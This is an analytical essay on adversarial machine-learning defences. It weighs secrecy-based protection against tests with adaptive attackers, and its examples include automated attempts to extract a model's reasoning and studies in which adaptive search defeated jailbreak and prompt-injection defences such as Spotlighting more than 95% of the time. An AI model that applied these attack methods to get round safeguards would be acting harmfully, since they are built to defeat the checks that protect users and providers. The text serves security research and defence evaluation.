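OpenAI has since published figures from a test that used automated attackers, rather than counting what distillers had taken. The attackers adapted to the defences and tried to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. The figures combine results from six attacking models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*.

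| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The original safeguards failed in more than half of the attempts to obtain earlier reasoning. If each attempt succeeds independently at the observed rate, an attacker needs on average about two attempts per success against the original safeguards and 500 against the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the average rises from about four attempts to 111.

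OpenAI made changes similar to Anthropic's. It trained its models to refuse extraction requests and added classifiers for inputs and outputs. The classifiers also check what a model passes to external tools, because an attacker could ask the model to put its reasoning there. If somebody edits an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed it. Older models cannot read the new models' protected reasoning.

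This was an internal test, and people may find techniques that the automated attackers missed. A low success rate also offers less protection when attackers can make many attempts. At 0.2%, 12,000 attempts would yield about 24 successes, and attackers could use any method that worked repeatedly in a much larger campaign until OpenAI noticed it. OpenAI therefore still relies on closing accounts, and acts against several thousand to tens of thousands of them each week. It also shares signs of distillation campaigns with other providers, which makes it harder for a distiller to continue elsewhere unnoticed.

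## Whether a defence may rely on the attacker's ignorance

Many defences work only while the attacker doesn't know something, such as the model's weights or how many past queries a detector stores. Some researchers hold that a defence must withstand an attacker who knows exactly how it works. Others reply that this standard leaves out the system around the model, where delay, expense and the risk of exposure can stop an attack that would succeed against the model alone.

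### Kerckhoffs's principle

The stricter position comes from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Users can change a leaked key quickly, but replacing a leaked cipher means re-equipping everyone who uses it. Keys are also very hard to guess, because a modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values and a nearly correct guess is no more useful than any other wrong guess.

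A model's weights are the closest thing it has to a secret key, but replacing them requires retraining, and an attacker can often use a rough copy instead. In RAND's knowledge experiment, an attacker without the training data or the architecture still reduced the classifier's accuracy from 73% to 18%.

In machine learning, the principle has become a rule for testing defences. A defence passes only if it withstands the best attack by an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also give the attacker plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether anyone can break a defence, not how much effort it takes.

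### Nine defences tested in 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples, all from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper claimed robustness against attackers with white-box access. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that results from the way a defence works.

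Suppose a program rounds every pixel to the nearest of a few brightness levels before the classifier sees the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past this. Let g be the rounding step and f the classifier's output. Because g(x) is close to x, the attacker treats the slope of g as 1:

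∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at the rounded image g(x)

The estimate is imprecise, but over many steps it is good enough to produce an adversarial example.

Some of the other defences altered each image at random before classifying it. The attackers knew the range of possible alterations but not which one the defence would choose, so the choice was somewhat like a secret key. They averaged the gradient over many random alterations and produced images that fooled the classifier under most alterations. A random secret gives little protection if the same attack works for most of its possible values.

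Athalye and colleagues reduced four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy and two others to 5% and 9%, while the seventh kept 55%. The two defences without obfuscated gradients, both forms of adversarial training, kept 47% and 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the second faced smaller alterations.

The researchers point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. However, they tested each defence against the kind of attacker it claimed to resist, and left out a defence that claimed only black-box security. Their results therefore show that many claims of white-box security were wrong, but not that a defence is worthless if its developers openly assume the attacker doesn't have the model's weights.

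### Twelve language-model defences tested in 2025

Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in defences for language models. Of the 12 defences they tested, some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model reads while working for somebody else. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

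Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these defences, a fixed set of known attacks had success rates as low as 1%. An automated search designed to defeat them raised the rates above 95% for both. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

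The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences and picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each, so the defences cannot be ranked by these percentages. But the results show that a list of old attacks is a poor test of a defence. Anyone who relied on such a list would have estimated the risk at about 1%, when a determined attacker could succeed almost every time.

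The study does not establish what these attacks would cost a real attacker. The researchers consider a defence insecure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. If the cluster has eight processors and each rents for $3 an hour, the attack costs $576. An intelligence service could easily afford this, but it may be more than a fraudster expects to earn from one phishing page.

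### Defending the whole system

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that any attack succeeds with enough resources, so a defence should aim to increase the resources an attack requires. Real attackers choose the method that takes the fewest resources to reach their goal, and they usually know little about the model. A defence that works only against poorly informed attackers is therefore still useful.

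Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale activity, including attacks that depend on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system combines the results of several layers and does not respond immediately, so a spammer cannot easily tell what went wrong. If three layers each stopped 90% of spam independently, only one spam message in 1,000 would get past all of them. Real layers are not fully independent, because a message that looks ordinary to one may look ordinary to the others.

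Academic papers rarely measure such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured the time people spent.

A 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors shows why people's time matters. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they already knew about phishing. The contest ranked teams by queries, but a criminal short of time might prefer the faster method.

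Published success rates may also make attacks look easier than they are. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It argues that such attacks work less well on real cloud services, and attributes the gap to several common mistakes in how researchers test them.

### What real attackers did

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none involving adversarial examples. They also examined a commercial phishing detector, and most of the pages that had confused it were unlike anything in its training data.

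*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reports that the 100 phishing pages classed as evasive used simple tricks. Of these, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 used cropping and 13 had no logo, with some pages combining several tricks. Two researchers inferred these strategies from the finished pages, so they may have mistaken some accidents for deliberate evasion. None of the tricks requires the detector's weights, so hiding the weights would not have stopped them.

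Attackers can adapt to a defence without computing gradients. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* examined 1,551 malicious messages that users had reported over ten months. Many of the phishing sites were several weeks old when the attacks began, evidently because the attackers knew that security products often treat new sites as suspicious. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* notes that an attacker could also use random search, which follows much the same strategy as a gradient attack. When Apruzzese and colleagues considered whether real attackers compute gradients, they concluded, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

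The four cases that Eykholt and colleagues chose from MITRE's *ATLAS* catalogue are also weak evidence about criminals, because researchers carried out three of them. One is the Proofpoint case, in which the email filter exposed its scores, and another is Kaspersky's test of its own malware detector. In the third, researchers at SpiderSilk found a misconfigured server holding source code and login credentials that belonged to Clearview AI, which supplies face recognition to police forces. An attacker could have used the code and credentials to download information about the model and prepare an attack offline, but Eykholt and colleagues do not report that anybody did.

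Only the camera hijack, in which fraudsters fed synthetic faces into a face-recognition app, was a crime. The fraudsters did not need to know the model's weights, so a limit on attempts would have helped more than secrecy, which fits the second position. The Clearview case supports the first position, because an ordinary mistake exposed information the company had meant to keep private.

### RAND's audio and drone tests

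Zhang and colleagues used Mandarin recordings of 100 people to compare a gradient attack with cruder methods on a program that identifies speakers by voice. The gradient attack adds faint noise that makes a speech-to-text program transcribe the wrong words. In one example, the program transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", although the altered recording sounded the same to a listener.

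| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Gradient attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate, which discards some of the sound data, was by far the most effective method. Zhang and colleagues report that a 10% reduction did significant damage and that people could not hear the difference. An attacker can do this without knowing anything about the model.

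The comparison is unfair to gradient attacks, however, because the one tested was designed to fool transcription programs and the researchers used it on a program for a different task. They also mention FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition that needs only queries. It worked 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air, although typically in a quiet laboratory with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

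The simple methods left clear statistical traces, while the gradient attack was much harder to detect. The defender could also train the program on recordings with many different sampling rates. Attackers who now rely on simple methods might then have to use more sophisticated ones, so the rarity of gradient attacks today is limited evidence that they will stay rare.

In the drone test, the attackers knew everything about the models. Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet and tried to hide it from three object-detection models with patterns called patches. When they added the patches digitally, detection rates fell to almost zero. Printed patches could confuse the models at low altitude, but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft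 could take a patch the size of a football field.

Distance protected the Jeep even though the attackers had the model's weights. But the researchers used one existing patch method, and Athalye and colleagues would point out that its failure does not rule out other attacks. A better method might work from farther away.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a patch with a 99% success rate would reveal a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds, because a video has 30 frames a second and the patch would fail in one frame out of 100. This assumes that failures in different frames are independent. But successive frames look nearly the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden much longer.

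### Where the two positions conflict

The first position is about what a defence guarantees, and the second is about the cost of an attack. The earlier formula for spreading preparation costs, F / n + c, shows how they are related. F is the cost of finding out how a defence works, n is the number of attacks that use this knowledge, and c is the cost of each attack.

Testing a defence against an adaptive attacker who already knows how it works shows how much effort an attack takes when no reconnaissance is needed. If an attack still takes a lot of effort, the defence will keep working after its secrets leak, but if it takes little, the defence depends on reconnaissance being difficult.

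Suppose reconnaissance costs $20,000 once, each attack then costs $50, and each successful attack earns $500. A criminal who attacks once loses $19,550. After 45 successful attacks, the average cost falls to about $494 and the criminal makes a small profit. If somebody publishes the method, everyone else pays only $50 per attack. Secrecy can therefore protect an unusual system that attracts few attackers, but it is a poor defence for a popular one.

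Some researchers have worked on both problems. A year after Carlini and Wagner helped break the seven defences, they and Chen proposed stateful detection, which they judged by how many accounts an attacker would lose. Carlini and Tramèr, who worked on the 2025 study, also helped Debenedetti study attacks in which blocked queries cost more than answered ones.

Eykholt and colleagues accept that defenders should probably always assume the attacker suspects monitoring. In their detector, the remaining secret is the number of stored queries. This resembles a weak key, because an attacker can guess high with little extra effort when the detector's memory is short.

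The two positions conflict over which defences deserve further study. Eykholt and colleagues complain that reviewers expect a defence to work against every attack, but accept attacks that would be unrealistic outside a laboratory. They cite a defence paper rejected in 2020 after a reviewer called its method a clever version of gradient masking that only made attacks harder to design. Someone who measures security by the resources an attack requires would count that added difficulty as a benefit.

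They also counted 21 papers on attacks and four on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. The standard may be discouraging useful work, but it is equally possible that few of the proposed defences were any good. Both problems would be smaller if authors stated exactly what they claimed. A claim that no attacker can succeed requires a test against an adaptive attacker with ample resources. If the claim is that a defence adds $500 to the cost of an attack, it requires a realistic estimate of every step, including the cost of discovering the defence.

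### How secrets get out

An attacker may be able to guess much of a secret design. Zhang and colleagues note that developers tend to build the same kinds of system for the same task. Anyone who knew that an army used image recognition could be fairly sure that the system relied on a convolutional network. Researchers also publish new attacks, which attackers can read about as easily as defenders can.

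Information also leaks through the software that developers install. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a fake component for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, that appeared in late 2022 and collected usernames, system settings and private files from the computers that installed it. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and they were still finding others in early 2025. Some of these files could run the attacker's code when a developer opened them, which might give the attacker access to private weights or data.

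An attacker with white-box access may not need an adversarial example. Smith and Ingram argue that attacking the software or changing the model directly is often more practical. Eykholt and colleagues similarly see white-box access as a sign of a larger security failure. But a break-in may last only a few hours, and the stolen weights remain useful after the defender has fixed the vulnerability.

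Attackers can get the weights of an open-weight model without a leak. Developers who build products on such a model can still keep their own instructions, filters and monitoring private, but those parts then have to provide most of the protection.

### Automated attack design

Secrecy also delays attackers, because they need skilled people to work out how a defence behaves. Automated attacks could make that work cheaper. In one of Nasr and colleagues' methods, a language model proposed attacks and learned from the score each one received. This method succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a defence that adds optimised text to a model's instructions.

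Human experts are still ahead of automated attacks in some respects. Participants in the contest succeeded in every scenario they attempted, while Nasr and colleagues describe existing automated methods as slow, expensive and difficult to tune. One well-known method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise just 20 tokens of text. If a service flagged one in 1,000 of those queries, the search would produce about 256 flags. An attacker could avoid the flags by running the search on an open-weight model, but the resulting text might not work against the service's model.

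Evidence from 2026 is mixed. FAR.AI combined known techniques at random, without expert guidance, and found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but none for two other models. OpenAI's automated attackers often got past the company's original safeguards but rarely past the updated ones.

The OpenAI test also shows how defenders can benefit from automation. A developer who can run thousands of adaptive attacks before releasing a model may find weaknesses that a small team of testers would miss. But attackers can do the same after the release, for as long as the defence remains in use. A secret that once took an expert several weeks to uncover may therefore delay attackers much less in future.

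### What secrecy costs outside auditors

Hiding a model from attackers also hides it from independent auditors. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than query access. Without the weights, an auditor cannot properly test what a thief could do with them, for example whether a little fine-tuning would remove the model's refusals.

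Even small differences in access can change an audit's result. Based on Kaneko and Baldwin's query counts, an auditor limited to 500 queries might miss a weakness when shown only the model's text output but find it when also shown the logits.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It lets auditors query the actual system repeatedly, whatever kind of model it contains, with fewer risks than stronger access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since access that is enough for an informative audit may be too little for a rigorous one.

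Auditors who have a model's weights should also test it through its interface. According to Athalye and colleagues, one warning sign of obfuscated gradients is that black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. An auditor who relied only on gradients could mistake a model with obfuscated gradients for a robust one.

A developer can give auditors deeper access without publishing anything. It could run their tests on its own computers and return the results without sharing the weights. It could also give approved auditors logits, higher query limits and a description of the defences, under a contract that forbids them to pass the information on. Approved accounts would matter because monitoring designed to catch attackers may also flag an auditor's probing.

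Disclosing a defence only to approved auditors would let people who know how it works try to break it while outsiders remain ignorant, which satisfies much of Kerckhoffs's principle. But the developer could see what the auditors were looking for, and might control which version of the model they tested. A few auditors may also miss something that a wider group would find. Eykholt and colleagues give the example of AI-Guardian, a published defence against adversarial examples that had flaws. Its developers improved it after outside testers attacked it and worked with them on the problems.
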